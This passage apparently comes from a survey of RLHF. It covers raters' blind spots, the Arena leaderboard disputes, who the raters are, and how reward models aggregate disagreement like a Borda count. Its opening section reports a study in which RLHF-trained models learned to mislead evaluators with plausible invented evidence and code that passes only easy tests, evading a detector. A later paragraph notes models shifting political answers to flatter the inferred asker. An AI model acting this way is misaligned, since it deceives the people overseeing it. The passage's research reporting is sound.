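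### Mistakes that raters cannot detect

A generator trained on ratings may become better at producing errors that raters miss. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing people's judgements of a generator's output before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

In the first task, the generator read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the generator wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could write tests and run the code.

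The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's untimed judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Arena. For programming they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated what their evaluators did in a pilot study, and its correlation with individual evaluators (0.59) was nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

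| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators' overall error rate rose in all three settings, and in one they did worse than chance. If they had only become more generous, their error rate need not have risen, because they would have accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

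The evaluators' explanations suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the generator sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its faulty programs became harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. One such program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easy to find.

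Nobody had trained the generator to deceive, and its reward came from ordinary sources. It was enough that some wrong outputs scored better than others. The reward model also correctly predicted what raters would approve of, since approval did go up, but the raters were mistaken. The generators were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a stronger model or a patient expert.

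### Arena and Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known public dispute over shared biases concerns Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A version of the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time.

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the site, introduced a ranking with "style control". The idea is to estimate the effect of style on votes alongside the strength of each model:

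log-odds that A wins = score of A's model − score of B's model + c × (difference in style).

The effect of length can be separated from the rest of a model's advantage because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. Suppose a model beats its rival 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and its longer answers account for 0.30 of that. The adjusted gap is 0.11, equivalent to winning 53% of the time. LMSYS adjusted for length, headers, bold text and list items, and the accompanying analysis found that length had the largest effect. On hard prompts, the adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third.

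When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the version it had entered on Arena was an "experimental" one tuned for conversation, which ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed that this was the model Meta had released, then noticed that the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the ordinary release ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

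Style may not explain the whole drop from second to 32nd, because style control moved the experimental version only to fifth. The original adjustment didn't count emojis or a cheerful tone, so part of the remaining gap may be style that it missed. Another part may be a real difference in quality, because a model tuned for conversation could be better at conversation. Ranks also exaggerate small differences in score. On Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which ranks models by their results on capability tests, the ordinary version placed 15th of 101 at its release. The two lists cover different models, but this suggests that Arena's votes didn't measure the same thing as the tests.

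Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena leading up to the release, and another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard. Many of these researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They argued that a company gets an unfair advantage if it can test many variants and publish only the best score.

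Part of that advantage is luck. Votes are noisy, so the highest of many scores will usually be too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was only noise, but picking the higher of two noisy scores still tends to overstate a model's quality.

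Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. In one passage, the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants; in another, it reports about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen themselves. It estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of the time against an equally good model, and said the gain would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

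A variant that voters really do prefer keeps its advantage when new votes come in. Arena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. This argument holds only if voters like what makes a model good. If a company tries 27 variants and picks the one with the most appealing tone, new voters will prefer it too.

Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data can teach a model what does well on Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that the experiment doesn't measure gains with human voters, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model.

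Arena has since changed its rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy in force in 2026, requires a company that publishes a score for an early release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Scores from pre-release votes stay preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw the ones they don't want. The rules therefore address lucky scores and swapped models, but companies can still select for whatever voters like.

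Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. A rival ranking in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. NVIDIA has also trained on Arena's votes, and Arena uses more than 5 million of them to run Max, a service that picks a model for each user's request.

Style control can adjust only for features that someone has thought to count, so Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* in 2025. It can also overcorrect. If stronger models write longer answers because they include more useful content, controlling for length underrates them. Arena acknowledges the same problem with tone, since positive answers may also be better ones. To separate the effect of style from that of quality, researchers would have to change an answer's style while keeping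 its content fixed, and see whether the votes change.

### Separate scores, experts and tools

Developers can ask raters to score accuracy, relevance and other qualities separately instead of adjusting the votes afterwards. This makes it easier to see why an answer won, but a rater's score for one quality tends to affect their scores for the others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant. They also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, though neither quality depends on the prompt. They had apparently decided that the answer was bad and then marked it down on other qualities too.

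In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used a separate ranking for each quality. This markedly improved language models' judgements, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgements. A checklist of errors may still shift raters' attention. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who had first looked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other raters' scores did.

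Experts with enough time can catch more errors, but they cost more. Expertise without enough time may not be sufficient, as the results for Wen and colleagues' programmers suggest. Hosking and colleagues told their crowd workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers. At the study's median rate of just over £13 an hour, that covers less than three minutes to read two answers and check both for several kinds of error, so it isn't surprising that the workers missed most of the factual errors.

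Tools can make checking faster. An AI assistant might break a task into smaller parts, write test cases, criticize an answer or argue against another model in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had rarely tested such methods on subtle, misleading errors. The programmers in their study could run code, but they were falsely reassured when they ran only simple tests.

An AI assistant may also have the bias it is supposed to correct. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. Automatic detection can also fail. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on programs from their RLHF-trained model.

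Changing the reward worked better. A generator trained directly on whether its output was correct became more accurate, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong. This reward can be used only for tasks with checkable answers.

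## Who the raters are

Most raters share the bias towards longer answers, so hiring different people barely changes it. On other questions, such as how a chatbot should talk about religion or what counts as an insult, the ratings depend on whom the developer asks. A pool of raters is representative of a population if its ratings have about the same distribution as the whole population's would. The developer therefore has to decide first which population the raters should represent. This could be the product's current users, its potential users, or everyone its answers affect, including people who never use it.

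Suppose a company wants its chatbot to suit all adults in Brazil. It may recruit raters only through an English-language website. Students may be the most likely to sign up, and a handful of them may provide most of the ratings. The prompts may come from programmers in São Paulo. Even a perfectly representative group of Brazilian adults would then be judging answers to questions that most of them never ask.

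### Contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers when ranking outputs and flagging sensitive text, with a loose cutoff of 75%. This kind of test screens out careless workers, but also careful ones whose judgement differs from the researchers'. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognize.

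Nineteen of the contractors answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Nearly 90% had a degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). The customers who wrote most of the prompts came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. More than 96% of the data was in English.

Counting raters can also give a wrong picture of the data, because some contribute far more than others. According to Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company relied mainly on about 30 "select" workers, half from Upwork and half from Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons, so on average each of them had as much influence as four to six Upwork workers. The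 Mechanical Turk workers chose to do more work and were paid per task, which rewarded quick conversations.

Crowdworkers differ from the public in predictable ways. In a survey of 400 Mechanical Turk workers for *Mintaka* (2022), a dataset of trivia-style questions, 72% said they were between 25 and 44, and 61% said they had at least a bachelor's degree. Only 7% said they were Black, compared with 13% of the US population.

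Users who press a thumb button at least belong to the population that the developer cares about, but they select themselves. Suppose an answer satisfies 900 users and annoys 100. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the annoyed ones press a button, the developer receives 18 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. The answer then appears to have annoyed 36% of users, when it annoyed only 10%. Collecting more clicks wouldn't correct this bias, just as it wouldn't correct any other bias that raters share.

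Outsiders can rarely check who the raters are for current models. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

### PRISM

The PRISM dataset, whose inconsistent ratings came up earlier, was an attempt to represent a wider range of people. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Two samples of at least 300 people each, one British and one American, roughly matched their country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 country studies, with quotas to stop the countries with the most available workers from dominating.

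Participants judged answers to prompts they had written themselves. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two on anything, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the first message of each conversation, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to stay under 50 words so that length would not sway the scores.

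People from different groups raised somewhat different subjects. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. After the researchers controlled for the type of conversation, 11% of the links they tested between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. People from many backgrounds still discussed most topics.

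The choice of raters also changed which models ranked highest. Compared with the ranking from the whole balanced sample, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, LLaMA 7B fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this movement is probably noise, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people could barely separate the top ten models. Rankings also varied with the subject. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Arena's votes, but PRISM and Arena differ in their prompts as well as their raters, so the raters may not be the reason.

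In another experiment, the researchers drew a small group at random, treated the model it rated highest as the choice for everybody, and calculated how well that model suited the rest of the sample. Larger groups chose better. When only men chose, the result was usually worse for the US sample as a whole. When 100 white people chose, the average rating across the US sample was slightly better than when a representative group of 100 did, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white group, even though its choice left non-white people worse off.

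No panel of raters could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite out of four, compared with 25% for an average model.

PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample skews white, Western and educated. A sample that matches the census on three traits may still differ from the population in religion, income or willingness to do a 70-minute chatbot task for £9 an hour.

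### Does the pool shape the model?

The best-known early evidence comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. For each question, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the options with the share of people who chose each one:

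agreement = 1 − W / (N − 1).

Here N is the number of options, and W is the average distance answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, W is 1 and the agreement is 0.67. If the model always picks the fourth, the agreement is zero.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 matched very conservative and very liberal Americans about equally well, with scores of 0.772 and 0.768. For text-davinci-003, a later version tuned with human feedback, the scores fell to 0.661 and 0.711, because it often put nearly all its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no large group of Americans did. Across the models, tuning shifted the best match towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. Every model represented people over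 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly.

These models differed in more than their raters, and the polls can't separate the effect of ratings from that of written instructions or example answers. We therefore can't conclude from the polls that OpenAI's young, educated contractors are to blame.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the same polls and found that they largely matched the same groups best. The closest match was with less-educated people from the American South, nearly the opposite of the earlier result. The method may explain part of the difference. Elle turned reward scores into probabilities, so a model that scores the options similarly gives them nearly even probabilities. It will then match whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, regardless of what its raters believed.

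A reward model's scores also depend on the pretrained model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model rated variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. A finished model's tendency to favor certain values is therefore weak evidence about its raters.

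Experiments that change only the raters give better evidence. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. Men judged the answers less toxic than women did, and conservatives judged them more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and using white rather than Black raters made a difference of 4.7 points. Models tuned on women's ratings did 3.4 points better on toxicity than those tuned on men's.

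These differences are modest, and agreement on toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Knowing that a rater is a liberal or a woman doesn't help much in predicting how they will rate a particular answer.

Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) ran a more extreme test in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. For each of three models, they tuned two copies on simulated feedback derived from opinion polls. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's was the reverse. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 41% of the time for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences would have arisen by chance, and the study can't show how many because it had no pairs trained on the same audience. But in all five runs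 for each model, the average difference was in the direction of the feedback.

Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90/10 split as a stress test, and real audiences are presumably more mixed. But in an earlier experiment with human participants, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. If each company tunes its model on feedback from its own users, the model may drift towards them, attract more people like them and then drift further. Mixing in feedback from the general population counteracted this. In a single run with a smaller model, disagreement between the copies fell from 32% with separate feedback to 4% with fully pooled feedback.

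Political lean is also hard to measure because a model's answers can depend on who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on three standard questionnaires. But their answers moved to the right when the person asking was a conservative Republican, and this shift was eight times as large as the corresponding shift to the left. Part of the default lean may therefore be a response to the kind of person who usually gives chatbots political questionnaires.

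Who the raters are may hardly matter for some questions. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements by asking ten people per social situation which of two actions was better. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders favoured actions that showed a given trait at similar rates. These averages can hide disagreements over particular situations, but they are a reason not to assume that every rating task divides people along demographic lines.

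### When the answers are too alike

A representative pool of raters is of little use if the answers they compare don't differ in ways they care about. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, raters who wanted a faith-based answer will pick the best secular one, and the reward model won't learn that they wanted something else.

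*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Meta, compared people's preferences with language models' answers to everyday prompts. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers prepared to express secular or traditional values in one set, and self-expression or security in another. Their choices varied widely in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular, self-expressive side, a range that covered only 41% of people's positions.

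Some of the variety among people is probably chance. Each person's position on a scale rests on only about seven choices, so even people who picked at random would have ended up in different places. The finding about the candidate answers doesn't depend on this. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one focused on security 30% of the time. Making the wording more random did not reliably help.

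Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. In training tests on PRISM's prompts, models tuned on ordinary candidates barely learned a target set of values, while those tuned on the varied candidates beat the original model about 70–90% of the time. An AI judge both supplied the preferences and scored the results, so the tests show that the values had become learnable, but human raters might have produced smaller gains.

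The researchers used the technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. A subset of 2,215 participants is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

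### Reweighting a skewed pool

A developer who can't recruit a balanced pool can give some ratings more weight. Suppose 1,000 people compare answers A and B. One group makes up 10% of the raters but 40% of the users, and it mostly prefers B.

| | Share of raters | Share of users | Weight | Prefer A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The group | 10% | 40% | 4 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 65% |

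A group's weight is its share of users divided by its share of raters. Without weights, A wins with 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 65% = 60.5% of the votes. Weighting reduces its share to 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 65% = 47%, so it loses. A developer can apply these weights to a reward model's loss, as with reliability scores. Pollsters routinely correct their samples this way, and Santurkar and colleagues used the polls' own weights to calculate the public's answers.

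Weighting makes the result less precise, because 40% of it now depends on 100 people. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares, which gives 1,000² / (100 × 4² + 900 × 0.67²), or about 500. The 1,000 ratings are therefore only about as precise as 500 equally weighted ones, and the typical error rises from about 1.6 percentage points to 2.2. With only 100 raters, ten of them from the group, the result would move by four points if one member of the group changed their mind.

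Weighting also works only if the group members who took part resemble those who didn't. If the 100 raters are all young graduates, counting each of them four times uses young graduates' preferences in place of everyone else's in the group. Weighting also can't make up for a group that has no raters.

### Should a cross-section of the public decide?

The argument for a demographically representative sample is partly practical, since models tend to suit people less well when the sample leaves them out, and partly about legitimacy. Kirk and colleagues treat participation as a matter of justice, but concede that it remains limited when raters have no share in the profits and no guarantee that anyone will act on their answers.

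Even a perfectly representative sample reproduces a population's mistakes and prejudices along with its values. Santurkar and colleagues warn against simply maximizing agreement with the public, because matching some views, such as racist ones, would be undesirable. People may also want things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues cite participants who want chatbots to seem human, despite evidence that this can do harm.

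There is a strong case for using experts as raters when questions have a right answer. If most people can't spot a bug in a program, most of a representative sample will miss it too. Expertise helps less in judging replies to someone struggling with a loss. A grief counsellor may know which answers tend to comfort people, but not whether this particular person would want a prayer.

Another option is to give more say to the people an answer affects. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when text disproportionately affects a minority group, that group's ratings might deserve extra weight. Unlike the reweighting above, this weight would reflect the group's stake in the answer and could exceed its share of users. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, similarly argues that a panel should represent the people a decision affects, but says that how to do this is unsettled. Freedman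 also points out that values change. A system built in 1956 to its designers' standards would seem repressive today, so even a well-chosen panel needs replacing from time to time.

A developer can instead write a standard for how the model should behave and have raters or AI judges apply it, as Anthropic does with its constitution. Anyone can read and criticize a published standard, which isn't true of the tastes of 40 contractors. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement and may enforce a narrow set of values. A written standard is also open to interpretation, as the word "helpful" is.

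Developers can combine public input with a written standard. In its collective alignment survey, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the intended behaviour. It reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't. A survey of this size can detect broad objections, but a group making up 2% of the sample would have only about 20 members, too few to establish what that group wants. OpenAI also kept the final say over which objections led to changes.

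## What a single averaged score does with disagreement

Even when ratings are honest, stable and from the right people, the raters may disagree about which answer is best. A reward model gives each output only one score, so training has to settle the disagreement. Any formula that does this is an aggregation rule, even if the developer thinks of it only as a way of fitting data.

Voting theorists have compared rules for combining people's preferences since the 18th century. Researchers have recently applied this work to RLHF and found that its standard method amounts to an old voting rule with known faults.

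### Fitting one score is a Borda count

In a hypothetical example, 100 raters rank three possible answers to one prompt. From best to worst, 55 rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. For each pair of answers, the developer collects many comparisons, each from a rater picked at random.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
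| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

Most raters think A is the best answer, so it beats both B and C. But B has the highest average win rate, because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model, which turns gaps in score into win probabilities, gives scores of 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. A generator that maximized this score would always write B.

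The scores also get the vote between A and B wrong, implying that B wins 63% of the time when the true figure is 45%. No three scores could match the whole table, and the best fit matches each answer's average win rate but not the individual pairs. The best fit always matches the averages, because if an answer's predicted average were below its actual one, raising its score slightly would reduce the loss. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores rank the answers by average win rate.

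A Borda count produces the same order. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last. B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this equivalence for preference training. They assumed unlimited comparisons, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score. They also added a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Their version also covers pairs that are not picked uniformly, provided both outputs in a pair come independently from the same distribution.

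Real training never quite meets these conditions, because comparisons are limited and changing a network's score for one output also changes its scores for similar ones. The theorem therefore describes what the training objective favours, and an actual reward model may score outputs differently. But in a simulation with known preferences, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

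They also tested what happens when raters follow different instructions. In Anthropic's public dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of rating and a third on both, then gave them pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The reward model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the combined one in 25%. Pooling can therefore hide a conflict that the developer might have wanted to settle deliberately. The result isn't specific evidence of a Borda count, because almost any compromise would fall somewhere in between.

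Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range when the training data conflict. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the 25% to 13% in the better of two versions, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

### A third answer can change the winner

If the developer removes C, A beats B by 55 to 45 and gets the higher score, because the Bradley–Terry loss follows the majority for any single pair (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026, *Differential Voting*). Everybody prefers B to C, but C still changes the result because 45 raters put it above A. If every rater had ranked C last, A and B would both have beaten it every time, and A would still have won.

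Which answer scores highest also depends on how often C appears. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison from the generator. A gets the top score if C makes up less than 10% of the generator's answers, and B does if C makes up more. Two developers could therefore ask the same people about the same prompt and train their generators towards different answers, only because one generator produced C more often.

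Language models make this problem worse because they can phrase the same answer in many ways, and ten paraphrases of C count as ten competing answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives an answer less weight when many others are similar to it, but someone still has to decide which answers count as similar.

Paraphrases can do more damage when raters pick their favourite from a longer list. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, which GPT-3.5 usually answered briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. A large majority preferred GPT-4's answers throughout. When each comparison contained one answer from each model, the reward model scored GPT-4's answers higher. When raters instead chose among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it scored GPT-3.5's higher.

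The three similar answers split the vote. If 70% of raters want an informative answer and don't mind which, each of the three gets about 23% of the votes, and the short answer gets 30%. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists treats all four answers as separate options, so it gives the short one the top score. An informative answer would come first only if more than 75% of raters wanted one. Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced when raters compare ordinary pairs. It could matter more when they choose among several outputs, as on Midjourney.

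### Which voting principles fail

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, which are properties a reasonable rule should have. The example with A, B and C tests three of them.

| Axiom | Requirement | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Majority consistency | An answer that most raters rank first gets the top score | Fails: 55 raters rank A first, but B gets the top score |
| Pareto optimality | If every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score | Holds: B scores higher than C |
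| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two answers depends only on how raters rank those two | Fails: removing C reverses A and B |

The failure of independence is the weakest objection to the Borda count in particular. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of rankings into a group ranking can satisfy both independence and Pareto optimality, unless it always follows one person. Xu and colleagues use the same name for a different condition, that a new option should not change the existing options' relative chances of being chosen. The Bradley–Terry model's extension to longer lists assumes this, and real choices violate it whenever two options are nearly identical.

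Majorities can contradict each other. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can represent this pattern, called a Condorcet cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses such a cycle to show why. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one win requires a score gap of 0.69, so the three gaps would have to total 2.08. But going round the cycle returns to the starting score, so the gaps must add up to zero. The model therefore gives all three answers the same score.

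The original example has no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that whenever there is no cycle, some answer beats every other by a majority. Here that answer is A, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks another answer first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example of the same kind, in which three of five people like blue best but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6.

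Pareto optimality always holds if the reward model can give each answer any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that it can fail when the scores depend on a limited set of features. The paper studied reward models that score an answer by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding up the results, as the last layer of a real reward model does.

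In a simplified version of their proof, 60% of raters value two features equally, while 40% dislike the first and don't care about the second. The two groups rank three answers, with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), in opposite orders. The best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

Now suppose each answer also has a near-copy, and the copy of the third has the features (−0.01, 0.02). The 60% prefer this copy to the original because it gains more of the second feature than it loses of the first. The 40% also prefer it, because it has less of the feature they dislike. But the copies barely change the weights, which depend mostly on the larger differences between the three original answers. Nearly all the weight therefore stays on the first feature, and the copy gets a lower score than the original even though everyone prefers it.

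Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two. They restored it for reward models that are weighted sums of features, but only in an idealized dataset where the differences between compared answers are all the same size and are spread evenly across all directions. Even then, the scores could contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

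These proofs show that a failure is possible, but not that it is common. The answers in the example above are almost identical, so ranking them in the wrong order would do little harm. Large groups of raters also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. A failure would then give the higher score to an answer that is worse on every principle.

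### Strength of preference and distortion

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of its users come from richer families, most will prefer answers that leave the grant out. If mentioning it makes an answer one unit less useful to each richer user but ten units more useful to each of the others, the average user gains 1.2 units. Yet the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons and gets the lower score.

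The highest average isn't necessarily the right goal either, since it could give a small group with extreme preferences a lot of power. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores follow average usefulness if individual departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. They also proved that no method can always recover the order of the averages from people's comparisons of answers.

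Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can be. They gave each rater a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assumed that each rater's own choices follow a Bradley–Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(k × (u(x) − u(y))).

The number k measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At k = 5, a rater who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a generator could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility.

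If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k),

which is about 2.5 at k = 5. To see why, suppose 9.2% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 90.8% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.04. Every comparison then splits evenly, because a few people who nearly always choose the special answer balance many who lean slightly against it. The data look as if nobody cares, and no method can tell which answer is special. But its average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 of the others.

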